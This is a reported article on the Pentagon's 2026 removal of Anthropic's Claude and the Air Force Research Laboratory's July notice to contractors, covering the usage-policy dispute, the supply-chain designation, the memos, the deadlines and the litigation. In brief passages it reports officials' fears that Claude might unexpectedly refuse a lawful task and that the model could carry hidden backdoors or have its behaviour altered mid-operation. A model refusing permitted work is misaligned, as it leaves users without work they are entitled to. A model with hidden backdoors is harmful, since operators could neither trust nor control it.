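# The US Air Force's July 2026 order to contractors to remove Anthropic software

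## Why was the US military removing Anthropic's software?

In a notice dated July 9, 2026, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which runs the US Air Force's research and awards its own contracts, told its contractors to find every Anthropic product in their systems, report it by August 1 and remove it by September 1. The removal deadline was four weeks earlier than the one for the whole Department of Defense. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) first brought the notice to public attention.

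Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company whose main product is Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn patterns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarize documents and write software. The Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or "Department of War" and "DoW" in the Trump administration's usage) had used Claude since 2024. AFRL was passing on a department-wide requirement that came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon's leaders over who decides what the military may do with an AI model.

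### What Claude did for the military

The military first got Claude through Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software to armed forces. Intelligence and defense agencies began using it that way in November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits Anthropic later brought. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users that could analyze documents marked Top Secret. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into more of the department's work.

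That was a small sum for a company with $14 billion in revenue. The Pentagon had more at stake because Claude was the first model on its classified networks, and a senior administration official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications.

In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Claude. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described it as a chatbot layered on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

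Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that supplies militaries with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting (the Pentagon has since removed Claude from it). Maven used prompts (written instructions to a model) and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Claude could therefore contribute to the choice of a target, though it could not launch a strike. Pentagon programmers also used Claude Code widely. After the orders to stop, one official told Air Force Times, staff went back to searching some large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel.

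Much of this software reached the military through other companies. A company that contracts directly with the government is a prime contractor. A company that does part of the prime's work is a subcontractor, and it may have subcontractors of its own. The contracting officer is the government official with legal authority to sign and change a contract. Anthropic dealt directly with the Pentagon under the 2025 agreement, and it also supplied Claude to companies such as Palantir that sold to the Pentagon. Other contractors had built Claude into their products or used it to write code, sometimes with several companies between them and the government.

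### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. The Pentagon's version was looser than the public one because it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Those limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what Pentagon users typed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

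For some time, the department did not object to Anthropic's restrictions. In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

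From December to early March, Amodei argued the matter by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he believed that AI had enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law would not rule them out. He also thought Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept these terms. The emails were released on June 30. In *Anthropic*, a report on them for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) concluded that the dispute was over whether an AI company can bar the military from particular uses, and never really over access to Claude.

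The Pentagon said it had no intention of using AI for either purpose, but it objected to a supplier setting the rule. Michael said that federal law and department policy already prohibited both uses, and he called it "undemocratic" for a company to dictate limits beyond those Congress had passed. The official who spoke to Axios also said that the two categories contained considerable gray area, and that the department could not negotiate individual uses with a vendor or risk Claude unexpectedly refusing a task.

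Contracting custom supports the Pentagon's position. Suppliers do not usually tell the department how to use what it buys, "because otherwise you'd be negotiating use cases for every contract," according to Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), an NPR report. He added that this dispute was unusual because AI was new and largely untested.

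Two episodes increased the Pentagon's distrust. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The official in Axios said that after the raid that captured Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the military had used Claude. Anthropic denied this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described a similar exchange without naming the operation. It found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon his company had no objection to that use.

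The December meeting is the better evidence for the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, since no commander wants to call a vendor during an operation. But a company can't enforce a veto if it can neither see how its software is being used nor stop that use.

Anthropic's limits had some support from people with military and industry backgrounds. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the military's Project Maven, called them "reasonable" in PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* and said that large language models were not ready for national security settings, especially not for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to lawful-use terms for their Pentagon work. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines, and OpenAI later amended its deal with the department after trying to secure similar protections.

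### From ultimatum to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with the department, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats seem inconsistent, since a company that endangers national security would not also be essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

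At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that already depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that the company would keep serving the military for no more than six months. He added that, effective immediately, no firm doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

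A six-month phase-out counted from the posts would have ended on August 27. The Pentagon's chief information officer turned the phase-out into a 180-day removal order in early March and reissued the order in April, which moved the department's deadline to September 29.

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers the security of military systems, and it bars that supplier's products from specified government work. One of the two statutes Hegseth used defines supply-chain risk as the chance that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. No American company had ever received such a designation, according to *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown.

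Accounts give different dates for the designation because it happened in stages. Hegseth's February 27 post only directed his department to make the designation. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, the date the courts use. On March 4, Anthropic received two letters dated March 3, one under each statute. The public learned of the designation on March 5, when the Pentagon announced that it had "officially informed" the company, as Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported. CBS News uses that date for the formal designation.

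Meanwhile, the negotiations had not quite stopped. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The next day he wrote on X that there was no active negotiation.

Michael gave the Pentagon's official reasons in his March 2 assessment. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also described a risk that had grown during the talks, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operations, questioned a military use of its technology and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

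The first part of the government's argument has not held up well. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt a future version. That risk is harder to dismiss, though the department and its contractors test each new model before they use it. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI models. The remaining concern specific to Anthropic was whether the government could trust the company. The California court ruled in August that the designation before it was unlawful, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation on September 25, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department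 of War*.

### How the ban on all business with Anthropic shrank

Hegseth's post, taken literally, would have barred a company from defense work if it ran its customer-service chatbot on Claude. He never withdrew the post, but the ban shrank because the formal designation was much narrower and the government's lawyers would not defend the rest of the ban.

That same evening, Anthropic objected that Hegseth lacked the statutory authority for such a ban. After the letters arrived, Amodei wrote that the designation applied only to customers' use of Claude "as a direct part of" contracts with the department. Lawyers for Microsoft, which offers Claude in its own software, concluded that the company could keep supplying Claude to customers other than the Pentagon and keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense. Both companies had a financial interest in that reading. Paul Scharre,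 a former Army Ranger and executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had no such interest and agreed with them. In Breaking Defense's *Anthropic CEO says Pentagon ban less harsh than Hegseth had threatened*, he said that a designation stops people from using Anthropic's tools when they carry out a defense contract, and that Hegseth had claimed more than that.

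At a hearing on March 24, the government's own lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that he knew of no statute behind the commercial ban. He agreed that Hegseth's statement announcing it had "absolutely no legal effect at all." He also said the Pentagon did not intend to terminate contractors over dealings with Anthropic that were separate from their work for the department. When the judge asked why Hegseth had announced the ban, he answered, "I don't know." The government still declined to accept an injunction against the ban, saying the department was continuing to assess the situation.

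Meanwhile, Lockheed Martin, one of the largest defense contractors, said it would follow the direction of the president and the department and look to other suppliers of language models. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Trade associations told the court that their members did not know whether the Pentagon would reject products already on the market that contained code written by Claude.

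The limits of the narrower ban were not clear either. The government's lawyer agreed in March that a contractor could use Claude Code, under an ordinary license, to write software for a national security system without violating the designation then before the court. Mayer Brown told its clients in July that the designation under the other statute restricts the use of Anthropic's products in performing Pentagon contracts more generally. The chief information officer's removal order, which AFRL was passing on to its contractors, applied to all defense contracts.

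## What did the Pentagon's March directive order?

In a memo dated March 6, 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the whole department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Davies is responsible for the department's computer systems and networks, and her memo led to the July order to AFRL's contractors. Senior leaders received the memo on March 9, the day Anthropic filed its two lawsuits, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

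The chief information officer's office, which Davies leads, and the under secretary for acquisition had jointly recommended the designation to Hegseth, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Davies then wrote the removal order and kept the power to grant exceptions.

### Whom and what the memo covered

Davies titled the memo "Removal of Anthropic, PBC Products in DoW Systems." She addressed it to senior Pentagon leadership, the commanders of the combatant commands (the joint headquarters that run US military operations) and the directors of the defense agencies and field activities, which provide shared services to the rest of the department. These details come from General Atomics' *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), a one-page letter from the maker of the Reaper drone to its suppliers. Senior Pentagon leadership includes the secretary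 of the Air Force. The memo was not addressed to any company, so contractors would have to learn of their obligations from the offices that had hired them.

Davies told these leaders to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks" and from the lists and markets through which the department's offices buy technology. The second step would stop new purchases while the old software was being removed. The order went further than the section 3252 designation because it also covered ordinary office networks. Section 3252 concerns national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or command of forces.

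She wanted Anthropic's software removed first from the most sensitive systems, those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare. She wrote that adversaries "can exploit vulnerabilities" in the Pentagon's daily operations, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter."

That order of priority reflects how much harm a failure could do and is not evidence that Claude was running inside nuclear weapons systems. A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that its main task was sifting through intelligence reports.

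The intelligence work was probably harder to give up, because the United States was at war with Iran and the military was using Claude in the campaign. Mark Montgomery, a retired Navy admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them. A person was still involved in each decision, he said, but AI was doing analysis that used to take days. (His figures describe the whole campaign, and he did not say how much of the work was Claude's.)

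The Pentagon had no replacement ready. Eleven days after the date on Davies's memo, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

### Exemptions

Davies could authorize exemptions to keep using Claude past the deadline "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to the Reuters article *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026). The work had to be critical to a mission and directly support national security operations, with "no viable alternative" available. The unit requesting an exemption also had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk.

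The exemption is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's six-month limit, since a week later his chief information officer allowed that some units might need Claude for longer. It is also hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic might sabotage military systems, because the exemption was available only for work in which sabotage would do serious damage. The likely explanation is that a commander in the middle of a war may prefer a distrusted tool to no tool.

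Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, told Alper that the exemption reflected how hard it is for most vendors to certify that they have removed a company from their entire supply chain. A contractor might not be able to tell, for example, whether its software contained open-source code from Anthropic. Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests." But Davies had written the procedure for the Pentagon's own units, which she called components, so a contractor that needed Claude would apparently have had to persuade its military customer to apply.

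### What Davies asked of contractors

Davies wrote in the memo that the prohibition applied to all contracts with the defense industrial base, the Pentagon's term for the companies that supply it. Officials were to write the restriction "into all current and future contracts." Contracting officers had 30 days to notify their contractors, who had to certify full compliance by the 180th day.

CBS News read the memo as requiring companies to stop using Anthropic's products on work related to their Pentagon contracts. This was narrower than the ban in Hegseth's post, but it applied whether a contract was for missile software or office furniture. Contractors also had to give a formal assurance about products they might have bought from someone else.

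Notifying a contractor does not by itself change its contract. In its letter, General Atomics told suppliers to review the memo and their orders and take "appropriate measures, as needed, to comply," but added that nothing in the letter gave them authority to deviate from the terms of any order. A supplier might therefore have to replace some software while its existing delivery dates and prices stayed the same.

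### Why Davies issued the order again in April

Davies issued a second memo, stamped April 2. Breaking Defense obtained it and found it almost identical to the March memo, but Davies had dropped her statement that Anthropic's AI presented "an unacceptable supply chain risk." She again required removal within 180 days of the memo's date, so the 180 days started over.

Breaking Defense gave no reason for the reissue, but the timing suggests a link to a court ruling. On March 26 the California court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The judge delayed its effect until April 2, according to the law firm Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026). Davies's second memo is dated the same day.

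The March memo was also vulnerable to the injunction. In its August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California counted it among the documents that implemented the designation. The phrase Davies dropped in April stated the finding that the court had blocked.

The evidence strongly suggests, but does not confirm, that Davies reissued her order because of the injunction. The injunction required the government to report by April 6 on the steps it had taken to comply. MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026), a legal news service's summary of that report, lists among those steps a memorandum that the Department of Defense issued to senior leadership on April 2. Davies's memo has the same date and recipients. However, MLex did not name her or quote the memo, and the department could have sent its leaders a separate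 notice about the injunction that day.

Complying with the injunction did not require the department to stop the removal. The order left the department free to take any lawful action that had been open to it on February 27, before the president's and Hegseth's posts, and expressly did not require it to use Anthropic's products (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In the same April report, the government said that Defense would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers."

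Removing the phrase about risk made the April memo look more like an ordinary decision to change suppliers, which a customer can make without calling the old supplier dangerous. That reasoning works well for the Pentagon's own computers but seems weaker for contractors' computers, where the Pentagon was telling other companies which software they could use. To restrict contractors' software, the Pentagon still had the separate designation under section 4713, which the California injunction did not affect. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

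Mayrell (2026), in *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now*, a client note for the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, summarized the April report as saying that the government had rescinded earlier guidance restricting Anthropic, restored access to its products and directed contractors to reinstate its services. This seems hard to reconcile with the Pentagon issuing a near-copy of its removal order, but Mayrell was summarizing the whole government's response, and the lawsuit named more than a dozen agencies. The civilian agencies may have done most of the restoring, and the Pentagon may have withdrawn its March memo and replaced it on the same day.

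In its letter, dated only "April 2026", General Atomics still described Anthropic's products as an unacceptable supply chain risk, so the company was probably working from the March text. A supplier that followed the letter could not have known that Davies had dropped the phrase or that the deadline had moved.

### How the deadline moved to September 29

The deadline moved twice, both times because the starting date changed. Hegseth's six months came to 181 days, almost the same length as the period Davies used.

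| Starting point | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Six months | August 27 |
| March directive, March 6 | 180 days | September 2 |
| April memo, April 2 | 180 days | September 29 |

The 180th day after March 6 is September 2, because 25 days remain in March and April through August add 153, for a total of 178. The 180th day after April 2 is September 29, because 28 days remain in April and May through August add 123, for a total of 151, which leaves 29 days in September.

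The reissue gave everyone 27 more days, the interval between the two memos, because Davies reused the old formula for setting the deadline. Nothing suggests that she decided the work needed another four weeks. She could have kept the earlier deadline by writing "September 2" into the new memo.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dates the first memo to March 5, while CBS News, Alper and Breaking Defense date it to March 6. Counting from the court's date, the first 180 days would have ended on September 1, the day AFRL later chose for its own contractors. This is probably a coincidence, because AFRL cited the September 29 deadline to explain its choice.

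Breaking Defense found that an official website where contractors reported their compliance also gave September 29 as the deadline. The Pentagon was still working toward that date on September 11, when *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other models.

### From the Pentagon to the Air Force

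The Air Force did not issue its own order until May 21, 76 days after the March memo and 49 days after the April one. Breaking Defense reported that the Air Force memo was less than a page long and referred to "the recent directive from the DoW CIO", but found no explanation for the delay. Drafting such a short memo is unlikely to have taken that long. The Air Force may have been waiting to see what the courts would do, since the appeals court in Washington heard arguments on May 19, but no one has said so.

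The Air Force was late by the Pentagon's timetable. Davies had given contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors. If she kept that provision in April, as the near-identical wording implies, the deadline was May 2, almost three weeks before the Air Force told its own organizations what to do.

AFRL sent its notice another 49 days later, on July 9, when 98 of the 180 days that Davies had allowed in April had passed. Contractors hearing of the requirement for the first time had 54 days until AFRL's September 1 date. Others had heard sooner, and AFRL told anyone who had already answered an earlier notification to disregard this one.

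AFRL said it set the early date because it needed "administrative processing time" to be sure of meeting the Pentagon's deadline, and time for "any necessary modifications to your contract." This explanation is reasonable. AFRL had to collect and read its contractors' answers before September 29 so that it could report that they had removed Claude. If a contractor's work depended on Claude, a contracting officer might also have to agree to a new schedule or a different technical approach and sign a change to the contract by then.

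Davies set a final date and a period for notifying contractors, and left the steps in between to the organizations below her. Breaking Defense inferred from the dates on the memos that each organization needed time at the start to write its own instructions. Each also needed time at the end to collect the results, and both steps left contractors with less of the 180 days. A subcontractor could have even less time, because its prime contractor also had to gather answers before it could certify anything to the government.

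Because each office worked this out for itself, the deadlines differed. In mid-July, Mayer Brown warned clients that agencies, and even offices within the same agency, were sending demands with different deadlines and wording. Some prime contractors were writing their own versions for their subcontractors. A company with several Pentagon customers could receive several demands in the same week, each with its own date for removing the same software.

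## What did the Air Force's July letter say, and whom did it cover?

AFRL's notice of July 9 was one of those demands, and it went to companies that worked for the laboratory. It did not cover the makers of the Air Force's aircraft and missiles unless they also had AFRL contracts. In another account, the Air Force wrote to major defense contractors in mid-July about weapons IT systems. That letter is unconfirmed, and its sender, exact date, recipients and wording are unknown.

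### The wording of the July 9 notice

The notice's text is known only from Breaking Defense, which obtained it and quoted parts of it. The Pentagon and AFRL did not answer the outlet's requests for comment before publication. There is little reason to doubt the document, though, because it matches the instructions in Davies's memos and a government lawyer later described the same removal effort in court. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), written for the legal news site Lawfare, covers a July 30 hearing in the California case. James Harlow of the Justice Department told Judge Rita Lin that the Pentagon was still winding down its use of Anthropic's products and would finish by September 30, a day after Davies's deadline.

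AFRL wrote to "formally notify" contractors of a department-wide requirement for "the removal of all products and services provided by Anthropic." It presented the ban as the Pentagon's decision.

In the wording that Breaking Defense quoted, AFRL identified what contractors had to remove by its supplier and did not name particular products. The order covered anything from "Anthropic, PBC" or from its "subsidiaries, or affiliated offices or entities." (PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit.) That includes the Claude chatbot, Claude Code, and Anthropic's API, through which a company's own software sends requests to Claude. A contractor who read "affiliated" loosely might think it included Amazon, which The Jerusalem Post noted is an investor in Anthropic. In federal contracting, though, an affiliate is normally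 a company that controls another or shares an owner with it, and AFRL is very unlikely to have wanted its contractors to give up Amazon.

Contractors had to find all their uses of Anthropic's products and report them by August 1, 23 days after the date on the notice. They reported through a publicly accessible online form hosted by Microsoft. Because August 1 was a Saturday, a company that read the notice the day it was written had 16 full working days to search its systems and reply.

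They then had until September 1 to remove everything they found. Breaking Defense does not mention any exemption in the notice or any penalty for missing either date. It also does not report whether a contractor that found nothing had to say so. Davies had allowed exemptions in her March memo, but a contractor reading only AFRL's notice might not have known about them.

AFRL said it was finishing 28 days before the Pentagon's deadline to allow time for paperwork and contract changes and "to ensure a smooth transition." The letter refers to changing "your contract," which indicates that AFRL was writing to companies that dealt with it directly.

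Breaking Defense concluded from AFRL's mention of an earlier notification that at least some contractors had heard of the September 1 date before July 9. That isn't certain, because the earlier messages might have given a different date or none. But the mention does show that the notice was partly meant to reach contractors who had not yet replied.

### AFRL's contractors and the makers of weapons

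AFRL pays companies and universities to develop technology that the Air Force might use in the future. Other Air Force offices buy aircraft and missiles under separate contracts. Large weapons manufacturers also do research for AFRL. Such a manufacturer would have had until September 1 to comply under its research contract and until September 29 under an aircraft contract, unless the office buying the aircraft had also set an earlier date.

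Breaking Defense did not name any recipients of the notice or report how many there were. It also quoted very little of the Air Force's own service-wide order of May 21, so it is unknown whether that order required the offices that buy weapons to write to their suppliers. Davies, however, had already asked contracting officers throughout the department to do so.

The Pentagon had separately approached the large manufacturers much earlier. In February, before Hegseth's ultimatum expired, it planned to ask "all the traditional primes" whether and how they used Claude, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The primes are the big companies that supply equipment such as fighter jets and weapons systems. A Lockheed Martin spokesperson confirmed that the department had contacted the company about its reliance on Anthropic, ahead of "a potential supply chain risk declaration."

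Boeing's defense division told Axios that it had no active contracts with Anthropic. A Boeing executive added that the company had once sought a partnership but could not reach an agreement, and that Anthropic had been "somewhat reluctant to work with the defense industry." The lack of a contract would have shortened Boeing's search, but the company would still have had to check for Claude in software it bought from others.

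Air Force Times reported that after the ban, the department ordered contractors, including major defense firms, to assess and report their reliance on Anthropic's products. AFRL's July request was similar. By then, at least one of the largest weapons makers had already done a version of this assessment, so a new Air Force letter would have been a reminder or a tighter deadline. The companies' published comments are about the earlier requests and cannot be taken as reactions to anything the Air Force sent in July.

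### The unconfirmed letter of mid-July

In the story of the mid-July letter, the Air Force told major defense contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons IT systems and later reversed itself. By contrast, the passages Breaking Defense quoted from the July 9 notice don't mention weapons or single out large companies.

The other records that might be expected to mention such a letter do not. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in August, it described Davies's memo and defense contractors' reaction to the ban, but no Air Force letter. Harlow did not mention one either when Lin asked him about the removal. These omissions are weak evidence that no such letter exists, because the court was ruling on decisions made in February and March, and Harlow's answer was short and covered many agencies.

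One possible explanation is that someone described the July 9 notice loosely. Breaking Defense put "Air Force" in its headline and named the laboratory only in the article. TechNews, a Taiwanese technology site, retold the story on July 13 under a headline about an internal Air Force order, and named the laboratory in the text. A reader of this coverage could easily have remembered the notice as an Air Force order from mid-July.

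That explains the date and the sender but not the recipients or the scope. To turn the July 9 notice into the mid-July letter, someone would also have had to replace AFRL's contractors with the major weapons makers and narrow "all products and services" to those in weapons systems. Both details could have come from earlier news coverage, since Axios had reported on the approach to the manufacturers and CBS News had reported that Davies's memo covered systems for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. A careless summary could have combined these reports with AFRL's notice, but that would take more than one mistake.

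The other possibility is that a different part of the Air Force sent its own letter. This would not be surprising, because the May 21 order applied to the whole service and the offices that buy weapons had the same duty as AFRL to notify their suppliers. In mid-July, the law firm Mayer Brown was already warning clients about conflicting demands from offices within the same agency. If the story is right about the recipients and the subject, there must have been a second document. We can't tell from the existing evidence whether it is right, and the July 9 notice remains the only Air Force letter to contractors whose wording and dates have a documented source.

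### What "weapons IT systems" could mean

The closest legal term is "national security system" in section 3252. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained that the term includes intelligence and command systems, as well as "equipment that is an integral part of a weapon or weapons system."

A missile's guidance computer would be that kind of equipment. Palantir's Maven is better described as an intelligence or command system, because it is not part of any weapon. The systems Davies wanted to clear first could include both kinds. A missile maker's ordinary office computers would normally be neither.

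The amount of work for contractors would have depended heavily on the meaning. If the Air Force meant only the computers inside weapons, contractors probably had very little to remove. The former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn had described Claude as a chatbot with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Contractors might have had much more to remove if the Air Force also meant the tools that engineers use to write and test the software for those computers, since Claude Code could have helped to write a program for an aircraft without Claude running on the aircraft itself.

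### Did the notice cover a contractor's whole business?

Breaking Defense reported that AFRL asked contractors to find all use of Anthropic "anywhere in their systems." That phrase is the reporter's summary, not a quotation from the notice. Read literally, it would include a computer that a company uses only for payroll or for civilian customers.

AFRL probably meant the systems that companies used for their Pentagon work. It was passing on a requirement that Davies had attached to defense contracts, and the government no longer defended Hegseth's wider ban. According to Parloff, Harlow told Lin three weeks after the notice that Hegseth had no legal authority beyond the "covered procurement actions" in section 3252, which are purchases connected with national security systems. A demand to remove Claude from a contractor's civilian business would have gone well beyond that authority.

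Even when limited to defense work, the notice appears broader than section 3252. Under the regulations for that statute, a contractor's equipment counts if its contract with the agency requires the equipment, or requires significant use of it to do the work. The rules exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract," as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted. An engineer's use of Claude to summarize meetings about an AFRL project might well be incidental in this sense. Nothing that Breaking Defense quoted from the notice contains a similar exception. (The separate designation under section 4713 was also in force at the time, so the limits of section 3252 do not by themselves show that AFRL overstepped.)

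Many companies cannot easily separate their defense work from the rest of their business. A software firm may keep one code library for its military and civilian products, or give all its engineers the same programming assistant. Such a firm would have had to build separate tools for its Pentagon contracts or stop using Claude altogether. Stopping would often be cheaper, and the firm could give AFRL a simpler answer.

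Contractors also had a commercial reason to read the demand broadly. In her August ruling, Lin pointed out that the department could enforce Hegseth's original ban by "quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. A company might never learn why it lost the work. Several law firms had warned clients that the government's actions might have broad effects and that defense contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

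Some companies had chosen the cautious course as early as March. In Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, defense technology investor Alexander Harstrick said that most of his firms had large defense contracts and were therefore "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements." They were replacing Claude with other services. At that point, neither AFRL nor the Air Force had sent any of the notices described here, and the only public statement of the ban was Hegseth's post.

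The government had not cleared up the confusion by the end of July. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, told Lin that the post, with its instruction to contractors not to do business with the company, was "still out there." Parloff reported that Harlow suggested the court could send the matter back to Hegseth if it wanted him to clarify whether the commercial ban existed. Two days later, AFRL's contractors had to report their use of Claude.

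### Subcontractors and Claude inside other products

AFRL addressed the notice to companies that had contracts with it, and the passages Breaking Defense quoted don't mention subcontractors. AFRL had no contracts with subcontractors, so it could not directly order them to remove software. But it could ask a prime contractor to account for everything in its systems, and the prime would then have to ask its own suppliers.

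General Atomics had already done this after receiving Davies's memo. In its April letter, it warned suppliers that it "may reach out to confirm your compliance" and asked them to answer any inquiry quickly and accurately. The letter shows how a demand addressed to one company could reach dozens of others that had never dealt with the Pentagon. But it came three months before AFRL's notice and concerned the department-wide order, so it does not prove that AFRL required the same thing.

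Anthropic was often one of those suppliers, through companies such as Palantir. The department argued in court that its ordinary power to choose what it buys was not enough to deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin was unconvinced, partly because the department had not raised the point when it made the designation. The argument still helps explain why the Pentagon, besides ending its own purchases of Claude, wanted contractors to search their products.

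AFRL's wording is less clear about Claude inside another company's software. If a contractor buys an office program from Microsoft that sends some requests to Claude, it could argue that Microsoft provided the program and that it bought nothing "provided by Anthropic." But the notice probably covers such software, because AFRL asked for the removal of all Anthropic products and services, and an exception for those sold by other companies would have left much of Claude's military use untouched. Breaking Defense also read the notice this way, and warned that users might not realize that an application relied on Anthropic.

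Software that Claude helped to write is harder to classify. Lin distinguished between contractors' products that "integrate Claude" and those that were "created using Anthropic's technology." The second kind can run without contacting Anthropic or containing any part of the model. Just as a report typed in Microsoft Word is not a Microsoft product, it is hard to call such code a product or service provided by Anthropic.

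Yet contractors could not be sure that the Pentagon saw it that way, as their trade associations had told the California court. Breaking Defense wrote of removing "prohibited code" but did not explain whether that included code written by Claude. AFRL did not answer this question in the passages of its notice that have become public.

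## What did a contractor have to do to comply?

A contractor that received AFRL's notice had to find every place where it used Claude, ask its suppliers to do the same, and report the results through the online form. Then it had to choose a replacement, test it, remove the old software, and settle any change to its contract. AFRL allowed 23 days for the report and 54 days for the whole job, so a company that spent all 23 days searching had 31 left for everything else.

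### Finding every use of Claude

Direct use is fairly easy to find. A company can look for payments to Anthropic, Claude software on its computers and network traffic to Anthropic's servers. This search can still miss some use, because in many companies separate business units adopted AI tools on their own, according to National Law Review's *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban* (2026). If an engineer pays for Claude personally and uses it at work, the payment won't appear in the company's accounts.

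Indirect use is much harder to spot. Many commercial programs and cloud platforms include Claude as one of several models, and an employee may see only a button marked "summarize." Pressing it sends the text to the software vendor's servers, which pass it on to Claude. The contractor's network records then show a connection to the vendor but not to Anthropic. Some programming assistants from other companies let each engineer pick Claude from a menu, so someone has to check the settings as well as the list of products the company owns.

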